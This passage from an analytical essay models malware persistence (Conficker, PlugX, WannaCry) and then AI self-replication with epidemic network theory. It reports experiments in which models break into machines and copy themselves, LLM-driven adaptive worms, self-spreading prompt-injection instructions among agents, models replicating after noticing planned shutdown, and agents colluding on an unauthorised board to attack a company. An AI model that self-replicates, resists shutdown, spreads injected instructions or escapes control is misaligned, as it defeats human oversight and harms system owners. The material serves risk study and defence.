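Defenders also have less reason to look for a worm as it becomes rare. In February 2014 Jisc, which runs the network used by British universities, announced that it had switched off its own monitoring for Conficker because it produced only a handful of alerts a day (Jisc, 2014). The SIS model assumes a constant recovery rate, but in practice the rate may fall as infections become rarer, which would make the last cases slower to disappear.

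Counts from later years use different measures. Nearly seven years after the worm appeared, DomainTools reported that over 700,000 infected addresses were still contacting the sinkholes. The security company Trend Micro counted over 2.5 million infections across the whole of 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. Because this is a yearly total, it doesn't mean that Conficker had grown since 2015. The evidence from 2026 comes from individual industrial sites.

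### PlugX and infected USB drives

Chinese espionage groups have used PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, since about 2008. In 2020 a group known as Mustang Panda modified it to spread on USB drives so that it could reach computers without an internet connection, according to The Record. The worm hides the files on a drive and puts a shortcut in their place. Anyone who opens the shortcut sees their files as usual, but also installs PlugX, which then infects other drives plugged into the same computer.

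Szappanos, in *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, describes separate local outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. One would expect this pattern if most USB drives circulate locally and a few travel long distances.

Infected machines contacted a server at a fixed IP address, but Mustang Panda eventually abandoned the server. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired the address for $7 and set up a sinkhole there. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that the sinkhole recorded more than 2.5 million IP addresses from over 170 countries in six months, but only 90,000 to 100,000 a day. The daily figure is probably a better guide to the number of infected machines, because one machine can use many addresses over six months. It leaves out machines without an internet connection, which the USB component was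 added to reach.

A cleaned computer can catch PlugX again from a drive it infected earlier, much as a hub can be reinfected by its neighbours, but the computer doesn't need many contacts for this to happen. An infected drive can sit in a drawer for years and still infect the next computer it is plugged into, so its recovery rate is close to zero unless someone cleans or discards it.

Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove the PlugX worm through the sinkhole. The server can send one reply that triggers PlugX's built-in command to delete itself, but this leaves USB drives infected. It can instead send six replies to install a program that also cleans USB drives, but the program reaches only drives plugged in at that moment and has to rearrange the owner's files. They called the worm "nearly unstoppable" because of the way it spreads.

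Governments mostly used the simpler command. Thirty-four countries requested the sinkhole's records, 22 expressed interest in removing the worm, and ten went ahead, supervised by the Paris prosecutor's office and French police. These ten sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 U.S. computers and networks between August 2024 and January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

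Even if the two figures don't overlap, they total fewer than 9,800, about a tenth of the addresses that contacted the sinkhole on a typical day. The first campaign sent nearly 11 messages per address, possibly because several machines shared an address or because USB drives kept reinfecting the same machines. In the SIS model above the threshold, curing a tenth of the infected machines once has no lasting effect, because λ stays the same and the prevalence returns to its earlier level.

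### Legal powers to clean other people's computers

The FBI needed nine warrants for its PlugX operation, and they covered only computers in the United States. It first tested the delete command to check that it would not disrupt the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. According to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*, the FBI didn't warn owners in advance because the hackers might change the malware in response. Internet providers passed on notices afterwards. US authorities had used a similar power in January 2024 against a network of hundreds of hacked routers, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* attributes to Russian military intelligence.

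For the international campaign, Sekoia built a website where each participating country could choose which of its own networks to clean. This respects national jurisdiction, but a traveller's USB drive can still bring PlugX back into a country that has removed every copy.

Remote removal also depends on how well the malware's encryption protects its commands. PlugX's encryption is weak, so whoever controls its server's address can send commands to infected machines. Conficker's author used stronger encryption to stop anyone who registered a control domain from taking over the machines. The working group's sinkholes could therefore block the author's instructions but couldn't simply order the worm to delete itself.

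### A counter-worm and a kill switch

The worm Blaster appeared in August 2003, at the start of what *Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) calls the big years of network worms. About a week later, someone released Welchia, a worm that entered through the same security hole, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. If the patch was installed, the machine became immune to Blaster. Welchia found machines by scanning, as Blaster did, so it needed no map of the network.

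However, Welchia entered and restarted machines without their owners' permission, and its scanning overloaded many networks. Defenders then had two worms to remove, although Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004. Owners were also patching their machines at the time, so it's hard to say how much Welchia contributed to Blaster's decline.

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, reached more than 150 countries within hours in May 2017. When it started, it checked for a particular domain and stopped if the domain responded. A researcher registered the domain, not knowing at first that it worked as a kill switch. This cut the infection rate almost to zero on machines that could reach the domain, without anyone having to find or clean them, but it didn't fix the security hole that the worm had used.

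*Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) reports that WannaCry still spreads inside industrial networks with no internet access. The worm stops if its kill-switch domain responds, but the domain never responds there unless the operator sets up a copy on the internal network. Isolating a network makes it harder for a worm to get in, but here it also keeps the kill switch from working.

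### When viruses run out of hosts

The boot and macro viruses of the 1990s faded largely because new computers and software could not spread them. Boot viruses were already declining under Windows 95, and they lost their route into new computers when manufacturers stopped including diskette drives.

Macro viruses relied on Word running the macros in a document without the user's permission. Word 97 warned users before opening a document with macros, and Word 2000 by default ran only macros with a trusted digital signature. People who had never heard of macro viruses got this protection when they upgraded. In 2011 Microsoft distributed an update that stopped programs on USB drives from starting automatically, which blocked one of the ways Conficker could infect machines that had the update.

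Changes such as a new operating system can achieve the near-total coverage that random immunisation needs on a large scale-free network, because they eventually reach almost every machine, including the hubs. In a population of similar machines, a virus with an R of 5 would fall below the threshold once four-fifths of its possible hosts had gone, without anyone having to find the infected machines.

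As with the poorly protected machines of the 1990s, grouping matters: a site that keeps all its old computers can still sustain a virus.

### Machines that nobody maintains

Offices typically replace computers every three to seven years, but factories and power plants expect control systems to last for decades. Carhart and Hoff, who investigate security incidents for the industrial security company Dragos, say that finding 10 to 70 different old infections at one site is not unusual. Many of the machines are too old for current antivirus software, contracts may forbid changes to them, and patching may be possible only once or twice a year. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), Carhart's summary of the work, adds that many companies are monitoring these networks for the first time in years. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) covers an earlier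 case, Conficker at a German nuclear power plant in 2016.

Dragos mostly sees companies that ask for help, so its experience shows that old worms are still spreading but not how common they are.

A machine that nobody cleans stays infected whether or not the worm can still spread. In the model, such a machine has a recovery rate δ close to zero, which makes λ = ν/δ very large. The shape of the network then has little effect on how long the infection persists, because it can last as long as the machine does.

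A small number of such machines can account for nearly all the infections that remain after a long decline. Suppose a million machines are infected and there are no new infections. The infection lasts one year on average on 99 per cent of them, and 20 years on the other 1 per cent, which are neglected. After ten years, about 6,100 infections remain, all but about 45 of them on the neglected machines. Conficker's decline showed no clear slowdown of this kind up to 2014, but the industrial infections of 2026 are what one would expect to remain after such a slowdown.

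Sites that do try to clean up also face reinfection. Carhart and Hoff regularly see contractors' laptops and USB drives bring worms back, and say this is one of the main reasons clean-ups fail. A site that cleans its machines one at a time, without patching them or controlling what people plug in, may have to start again.

There is little sign that hubs helped these worms persist. Conficker, Blaster and WannaCry scanned for machines, so they didn't depend on a few highly connected ones. Piracy and technological development explain most of the differences between countries in Conficker's peak. A shared file server or a laptop that a technician takes to many plants could act as a hub, and protecting it would probably help. It is unclear whether hubs helped PlugX persist, because the sinkhole recorded which addresses contacted it but not which drives had been in which computers.

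## AI models that copy themselves to new machines

Blaster and WannaCry each entered machines through a security hole that their authors had chosen in advance, so a single patch could stop each of them. A self-copying model, an AI system that installs and runs its own weights and software on other machines, could look for a different way into each one. The weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. They make the model far larger than an ordinary worm, and many machines can't run a capable model.

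Treating such a system as an infection requires knowing how many machines can host a copy, how quickly a running copy produces new ones, and how quickly copies disappear. Experiments since 2025 have produced numbers for the first two but very little data on the third.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, taking a model's weights from its developer, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running there. The leading models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they could do many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. According to AISI, they were good at obtaining computing power but bad at installing copies on it and keeping their access. One task tested whether a model could deploy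 copies of itself across a network, and whether a copy could then do the same. An epidemic depends on this ability, because the spread stops if the copies can't copy themselves.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested the whole process instead of its parts. They used mainly open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and gave each one software for running commands. Each system of model and software had to move its files to a second machine, install whatever was missing there and start a copy that would keep working if the original stopped. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

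Each system had only ten trials, so these rates are rough. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and seven in ten with a true rate from 35 to 93 per cent. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* had already found statistical gaps in an earlier paper from the same university, which reported rates of 50 and 90 per cent for two models.

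Pan and colleagues also told the systems to replicate and gave them a target they could already access. In a separate scenario without that instruction, some systems working on an unrelated task copied themselves after coming across signs that people intended to shut them down.

### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, extended earlier tests by requiring models to break into a machine before copying themselves to it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. According to Live in the Future, Palisade made the task easier by telling the models to replicate, approving their commands automatically, and giving them unpatched targets with GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models.

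According to The Slop News, an AI-written news site, Claude was installing Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and not copying itself. Claude's own weights aren't public. Its score therefore applies only to the first generation, and any further spread would depend on Qwen. The better of the two Qwen models that Palisade tested succeeded in only 33 per cent of attempts. If each copy got two attempts before someone removed it, the reproduction number R would be 0.66 at Qwen's rate, compared with 1.6 at Claude's, and the chain would soon die out.

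Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm that uses an open-weight model small enough to fit on a single data-centre GPU. They released it from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. In 15 week-long runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run and reached as many as seven generations.

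Attempts to take full control of a machine succeeded 44 per cent of the time. If all machines had been equally hard to capture, five attempts on each would have captured about 94 per cent of them. The worm captured 70 per cent in a week, so some machines were evidently much harder than others. It then installed a running copy of itself on 88 per cent of the machines it captured, using tools that Guan and colleagues had written for the purpose.

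Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. Copies on the other machines have to send their requests to a copy on a GPU machine, so those five are in effect hubs, even though every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues write that the worm keeps running if any subset of the infected machines is disabled, because requests move to the remaining GPU machines. But disabling all the GPU machines would stop it, unless the attacker supplied a model from elsewhere. The main runs didn't test this, since a shared pool of GPUs did the computing for every copy. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up its own model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

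The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. Growth was linear at first and then slowed, probably because the worm infected the easy machines early and took longer on each later one. The experiment therefore doesn't yield a constant infection rate ν for the SIS model. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would in reality.

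The test network was also easy to spread through because every machine had at least one planted flaw and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. Nobody cleaned infected machines, so the recovery rate δ was zero. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists measures that would still break the worm's routes: segmenting the network, revoking stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching.

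Patching may protect a machine less than it did against older worms, because Guan and colleagues' worm can try another weakness in the same machine. They warn that surviving copies could retake machines that defenders have cleaned. The worm also read published advisories to attack machines whose flaws became public after its model's training ended, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Unless owners close every weakness the worm can find, their machines behave more like nodes in the SIS model than in the SIR model.

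### Spreading over household devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic on 12 October 2026, argues that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across much cheaper hosts, such as smart ovens and unbranded Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect the spread to be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days.

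The study tested separate parts of this process. In one experiment, the researchers split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. People set up this cluster, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

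Another experiment tested installation on unfamiliar hardware, which ordinary malware handles badly. A model with 9 billion parameters got a second model of similar size running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their installation success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

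Notes could therefore make R rise during an outbreak. If each copy had time for two installation attempts and nothing else could go wrong, a success rate of 45 per cent would give an R of 0.9, and 84 per cent would give 1.7. An outbreak could start below the epidemic threshold and cross it if it lasted long enough for notes to accumulate. Most outbreaks would die out before then, because at an R of 0.9 they would produce only about ten copies on average.

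The test closest to a real outbreak used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. According to 量子位, GLM-5.2 was installing a separate model with 8 billion parameters. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

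Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) add that the controlling model ran elsewhere. This objection matters most for an epidemic model, because the small models on the devices weren't doing the spreading, and turning off the controlling model would have ended the outbreak. The orders to spread matter less, since an attacker could give them too.

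Anthropic's researchers concede much of this. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they call the results an upper bound because the targets had no authentication, and that they say they don't yet have "a full rogue replicator".

### The size of the weights

Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that a large model could spread unnoticed, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. The strength of this objection depends on the model's size. The table gives approximate sizes for weights compressed to four bits per parameter and the time needed to send them at 100 megabits per second.

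| Parameters | Size of weights | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 40 seconds |
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 5 minutes |
| 26 billion | 13 GB | 17 minutes |
| 123 billion | 62 GB | 1.4 hours |
| 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | 2.3 days |

The last row shows the size that Nolan gives for some of the largest current models, which need a data centre to run. The objection is strong for these models, but a model with 8 billion parameters is no bigger than the file of a long film. Copies also needn't send their weights to one another. Zhou and Freeman point out that a new copy could download the weights from a public website. This would look like an ordinary download, but the website's operator could block it. In Guan and colleagues' design, only machines with GPUs need the weights.

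Guan and colleagues' worm made no attempt to hide and left regular traces that monitoring software could detect, though they expect a malicious version to be harder to spot. Conspicuous traffic is also less likely to be noticed in homes than on company networks, because few households monitor what a TV box sends.

Memory and speed are tighter limits on household devices. The TV boxes have 4 GB of memory each, and a model with 8 billion parameters would fill all of it, leaving none for the box's own software. Ten days after Anthropic's study appeared, Saxton described running a model with 1 billion parameters on a home computer that also has 4 GB. The model had permission to control three devices, but it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. This was a single informal trial, but it illustrates how much less capable the models that fit easily on such a device are than those that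 can install themselves on other devices.

A cluster gets around the memory limit but runs much more slowly. If taking over a new device required 300 calls to the model and each produced 300 tokens, the 15 boxes would need 2.7 days at 0.39 tokens per second. The call and token counts are only illustrative, but the result fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation of a doubling time of days. The 15 boxes were also on the same local network. Few homes have that many, so a real cluster would have to pass its intermediate results between homes over the internet, which would probably make it even slower.

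The number of possible hosts is nevertheless large. According to 量子位, Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked devices, controlled more than two million at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, these devices could hold about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, which together would produce about 52,000 tokens per second at the measured speed.

These limits don't apply to instructions that spread between agents already running on someone else's model. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* gives the size of the text files that define such an agent as about 50 kilobytes.

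### How many machines are weak enough

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the usual test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. But many real networks may also be poorly defended. The forum post *Adaptive agentic worms are here* estimates that at least half of US organisations are vulnerable to a worm with a library of known exploits, though this is its author's guess. The history of Conficker offers firmer support, since many Windows computers were still unpatched months after the fix came out.

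The share of vulnerable machines matters more to an AI worm than to a scanning worm, because each failed attempt uses much more computation. Slammer tried thousands of addresses per second, so it could spread even though nearly every attempt failed. Guan and colleagues' worm makes hundreds of model calls per target, and every target in their network had a flaw. If only one machine in 20 had a usable weakness and the worm couldn't tell which, it would have to examine about 20 machines for each one it could enter, and R would fall to about a twentieth of its value in that network. But an AI worm can exploit many kinds of weakness, so it should find more usable targets than a worm built to exploit only one.

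Better exploits would enlarge the pool of targets further. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) consider the main obstacle to another WannaCry or NotPetya to be obtaining exploits that work on widely used software, give an attacker extensive control and need no action by the user. They estimate that these two 2017 worms caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and another group had leaked.

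Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and successful forecasters, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median estimated chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such attacks that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

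The survey assumed that anyone could download the models and use them without safeguards. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos has since proved much better at developing exploits.

These estimates concern people who use AI to write a worm. Such a worm can be small and run on almost any machine because the model stays with the worm's author, so limits on size and memory don't protect anyone from it. It could do great damage before any model can spread by itself. The survey doesn't cover how likely self-copying is.

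### Slow spread and slower removal

An AI model whose copies doubled every three days would take about nine weeks to spread from one device to two million. That leaves more time to respond than Slammer did, which doubled every 8.5 seconds, but the owners of household devices can be very slow to remove unwanted software.

Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days while nobody removes any. Each copy produces about 0.23 new ones per day, so the infection shrinks only if the average copy lasts less than 4.3 days. If copies last a month on average, R, the number of new copies each one produces before it is removed, is about 7. If they last a year, roughly as long as Conficker infections lasted during that worm's decline, R is about 84. These figures assume that vulnerable devices remain plentiful and that the three-day doubling is realistic, which no experiment has yet shown.

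A copy divided among 15 boxes would be more fragile. If each box stayed infected for a year on average and the loss of any one stopped the model, the copy would last about 24 days, and R would be 5.6 at the same rate of copying. The copy would last a much shorter time if people switched the boxes off at night. Storing the same parts of the model on spare boxes would make it last longer but leave fewer devices for new copies.

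## How instructions spread between connected AI agents

A self-spreading instruction is text or stored data that leads an AI agent to act on it and pass it to other agents. It spreads without copying model weights, because every agent it reaches already has a working model. In the network theory, each agent is a node, and a link is any route by which one agent reads what another has written. An agent recovers when the instruction leaves its memory or stops affecting what it does.

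### Routes between agents

Instructions spread most directly through messages. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, connects to more than 50 messaging services. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports over 40,000 active OpenClaw installations. Agents in a group chat can read one another's messages, so each agent in a chat of 50 is linked to the other 49.

Shared files can link agents that never exchange messages. For example, one person's agent might write a report that a colleague's agent later reads to prepare a summary. The link runs one way, from writer to reader, and lasts as long as someone keeps the file.

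A message board links everyone who reads it, so it acts as a hub in a network of agents. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents with separate tasks exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on one unauthorised board in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

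Agents can be connected without anyone intending it. Wu and colleagues examined 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing agents. In one, two supposedly separate test environments shared a network by default, and three test messages passed between them. In another, each run had its own network, and the same kind of test failed to get a message across. A list of agents meant to work together can therefore leave out part of the contact network.

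### Degrees on Moltbook

The best-measured agent network is Moltbook, a forum launched in January 2026 where AI agents post and comment while people mostly watch. Three papers mapped who commented on whom in its first two weeks: *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026), and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026).

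| Study | Data up to | Agents | Links from commenter to author | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 5,981 | 70,145 | 11.7 |
| Hou and Ji | 2 February | 17,417 | 161,320 | 9.3 |
| Price and colleagues | 8 February | 14,067 | about 109,000 | 7.8 |

All three studies found that agents' degrees varied widely. In Holtz's data, agents replied to 11.7 others on average, but the median agent replied to only one. In Price and colleagues' data, the most active commenter had commented on posts by 3,473 other agents, while the most popular author had received comments from 423.

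None of the three studies gives a value for the degree exponent γ. Holtz reports an exponent of 1.70, but it describes the number of posts and comments each agent wrote, not the number of agents it was linked to. Hou and Ji plot an estimate of the degree exponent without giving its value. Price and colleagues avoid relying on fitted exponents for posts, comments and upvotes, partly because a few extreme values dominate the second moment. Moltbook clearly has hubs, but these studies don't establish whether it is scale-free with γ between 2 and 3.

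If every comment in Price and colleagues' data counted as a two-way link, agents would have about 15 links on average. The epidemic threshold would be 0.065 if every agent had that average number of links. The busiest commenter and its 3,473 neighbours would form a star with a threshold of only 0.017, calculated as 1/√k, where k is the number of neighbours.

Real infections could behave quite differently, because comments are a poor record of who reads what. An agent that comments on a post has presumably read it, but the post's author may never read the comment, and agents that read without commenting do not appear in the data. In Price and colleagues' data, 1 per cent of the links ran in both directions, compared with 20 per cent in Holtz's, which also included replies to comments. Neither figure measures how often text could pass in both directions between two agents.

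Many agents also became inactive too soon to reinfect a hub. Price and colleagues found that 46 per cent of accounts posted or commented exactly once, and that the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was 2.5 minutes. According to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), no stable set of central agents formed from day to day. This turnover would weaken reinfection between a hub and its neighbours, as in other networks whose contacts change.

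The maps are incomplete as well. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* counted about 290,000 posts up to 8 February, whereas Price and colleagues had about 20,000. Their data also include at most 100 comments per post, which especially reduces the number of links recorded for the most popular authors. The largest true degrees could be much higher than the measured ones.

### Two quantities called R₀

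Zhang and colleagues measured how well one self-spreading instruction infected OpenClaw agents on an isolated test network. In 2,250 trials with five AI models, the instruction installed itself, carried out its harmful action and passed itself on 63 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for the most resistant model to 84 per cent for the least resistant. In 90 further trials, no agent removed the instruction on its own over five restarts. In tests of up to five successive infections, chains averaged more than four infections when the text was copied exactly, but only three when each agent had to write it out again, because the wording degraded.

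To project these results onto 40,000 agents, Zhang and colleagues used an SIS model in which every agent has the same degree. They assumed that in each cycle of interaction, each agent contacts five others and 5 per cent of infected agents recover. They didn't measure either of these numbers, and they didn't fit the model to an observed outbreak.

They use R₀ for two different quantities. One is the number of new infections per infected agent in a single cycle, 5 × the success rate, which comes to between 2.0 and 4.2. The other compares the rate of spread with the rate of recovery:

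ln(1 + 5 × success rate)/[−ln(1 − 0.05)].

This gives 21 to 32, which corresponds to the reproduction number R used for other infections and has a threshold of 1. The per-cycle figure has no such threshold, because an infection that lasts 20 cycles can persist even if each infected agent infects fewer than one other per cycle. With one contact per cycle instead of five and a success rate of 63 per cent, the per-cycle figure is 0.63, but the equivalent of R is 9.5 and the infection settles at about 90 per cent of agents.

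Ignoring hubs probably matters little at such high values of R, since hubs make the most difference to weak infections. The assumption about contacts is more doubtful, because an agent with five fixed contacts can't infect 21 others unless its contacts keep recovering and catching the instruction again. The projection therefore describes agents that constantly meet new agents.

In Zhang and colleagues' model, prevalence is still 37 to 58 per cent if operators clean half of all infected agents in each cycle. They conclude that frequent cleaning alone can't contain the infection. But with one contact per cycle and the average success rate, the infection dies out in the same model with the same amount of cleaning.

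Their tests of defences also show why harmful actions are a poor measure of infections. Blocking the commands that the instruction tried to run stopped all the harmful actions, but agents still stored the instruction in 75 per cent of trials (79 per cent without the block) and passed it on in 70 per cent (76 per cent without it). Running the agents' tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment where changes to an agent's own files don't last, prevented infection entirely. None of the 50 saved or active OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues found online had sandboxing switched on.

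### Files that keep infecting

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured spread between agents with private memories. Each agent worked for a different simulated person, and text could pass between agents only in the files that these people asked them to read and write. The largest tests had 30 agents each. Starting from three infected files, the instruction reached 60 to 80 per cent of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 per cent of those running the two most susceptible models.

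Agents infected early infected 1.3 to 2.1 others each on average. This average, R, then fell below 1 as uninfected agents became scarce. The number of infections grew roughly linearly, by about one agent every two time steps, because agents didn't often come across a file carrying the instruction. Depending on the model, 18 to 55 per cent of the files that uninfected agents read carried it. Agents that read such a file adopted the instruction's goal in 69 to 100 per cent of cases.

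The most prolific fifth of infected agents caused 69 per cent of transmissions, while 53 per cent of infected agents infected no one. If every infected agent had been equally likely to cause each new infection, about 40 per cent would have infected no one. Part of the difference arises because agents infected early had longer to infect others. But the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, as one would expect of hubs. Each run had only 30 agents, too few to tell whether the degrees follow a power law.

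The files also acted as long-lived carriers. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. Some chains of infection stopped for more than 20 steps and then resumed. Clearing an agent's memory doesn't protect it from the next infected file, much as a cleaned computer can catch PlugX again from an old USB drive.

These figures partly reflect the design of the test. A server outside the network restored the instruction's full text whenever an infected agent produced a new file, which kept it from degrading. Without that server, or with a rule against sending files to unknown addresses, R would probably be lower.

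### How exposure changes behaviour

An agent can also pick up harmful behaviour from another agent's unfinished work, even if the work contains no instruction to spread. Wu and colleagues tested four AI models on 20 tasks. On normal versions of the tasks, the models took the prohibited action 0 to 5 per cent of the time. They took it 40 to 95 per cent of the time when given the record of another agent that was about to take it and prompted to continue. When asked directly to take the action, they did so 10 to 90 per cent of the time, and each model did so less often than when continuing the unfinished work.

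In a population of similar agents, R would be the number of others that receive an affected agent's work times the fraction of them that adopt the behaviour and pass it on. For the behaviour to spread, an agent would have to reach more than 2.5 others if that fraction were 40 per cent, or just over one if it were 95 per cent. But Wu and colleagues tested only one handover and measured harmful actions, not whether agents passed the behaviour on. They say contact rates, recovery rates and R still need to be measured in a real group of agents.

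The rates are also imprecise because each model attempted each task only once per condition. A model that took no prohibited action in 20 normal tasks could still have a true rate of up to about 14 per cent. The unfinished work came from a model the researchers had modified to refuse less often, and real agents may produce less persuasive examples.

The most important difference from a computer virus is that an agent may start the behaviour without catching it from another agent. If one task in a million led an agent to start the behaviour unprompted, and the agents together did a million tasks a day, at least one new case would appear on about 63 per cent of days. Removing every existing case would then not stop the behaviour from returning.

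### Overturning a convention

Pastor-Satorras returned to the role of hubs in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored. The study examines how many stubborn agents it takes to change a convention that all the others share.

The agents play the naming game, in which two linked agents each choose one of two words and score points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. Running AI models for every choice would have been too expensive with thousands of agents, so Passaro and colleagues used probabilities recorded earlier of how a model chooses given each possible memory. These came from four models from 2024 or early 2025, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

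The study compares a fully connected population with three sparser networks. In the first, the number of links per agent follows a power law with γ = 2.5 and ranges from 4 to 100 in a network of 10,000 agents. The second has γ = 5, so large hubs are rare. In the third, every agent has four links.

Left to themselves, agents running three of the four models agreed fastest when every agent could interact with every other, and slowest when each had four links, which took up to 12 times as long. Hubs settled on a word slightly before other agents because they took part in more interactions. For one pair of words, Llama agents never agreed in the fully connected population but always did on the two sparse networks without large hubs. They again failed to agree when the simulation kept reshuffling the links. Fixed neighbours therefore matter here, as they do for the reinfection of hubs, and a mean-field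 calculation would miss the effect.

To test an established convention, Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in full agreement and replaced some of them with committed agents, which always use the other word. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that changes the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median critical share over all models and word pairs. The last column gives the committed agents' share of all link ends, calculated from the degree distributions.

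| Network | Position of committed agents | Critical share of agents | Share of link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2.5 | hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| γ = 2.5 | random | 16% | 16% |
| γ = 2.5 | fewest links | 35% | 17% |
| γ = 5 | hubs | 6.4% | 13% |
| γ = 5 | random | 13% | 13% |
| γ = 5 | fewest links | 15% | 13% |

On the most uneven network, about 260 well-placed agents could have the same effect as 1,600 at random positions or 3,500 at the least connected ones. The last column suggests why. On each network, the share of link ends that committed agents must hold to overturn the convention is about the same wherever they are placed. Because the simulation picks links at random, that share is also the chance that an agent's partner in a given interaction is committed.

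A committed hub's influence on a convention is therefore proportional to its number of links. In an epidemic, a hub's effect on the spread grows roughly with the square of that number, because more links make it both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to more others. Only the second effect applies to committed agents, because they already hold their convention. An agent with ten times as many links has ten times the influence on a convention but contributes a hundred times as much to the second moment ⟨k²⟩, which sets the mean-field epidemic threshold.

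Adopting a convention also usually takes more contacts than catching an infection. One contact can be enough to infect a node, but an agent with five memories of successful agreement will usually keep using the same word after one mismatch. To switch, it needs repeated contact with the alternative, ideally from several neighbours. Sociologists call this complex contagion, and *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites Centola and Macy's 2007 paper on it. A new convention usually needs a sizeable group using it from the start, whereas a weak infection can start from one node and persist on a large scale-free network.

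Unlike the virus model, the naming game has no healthy state for agents to recover to. Once a population has switched conventions, the agents reinforce the new one among themselves, so removing the committed agents would usually not bring the old convention back.

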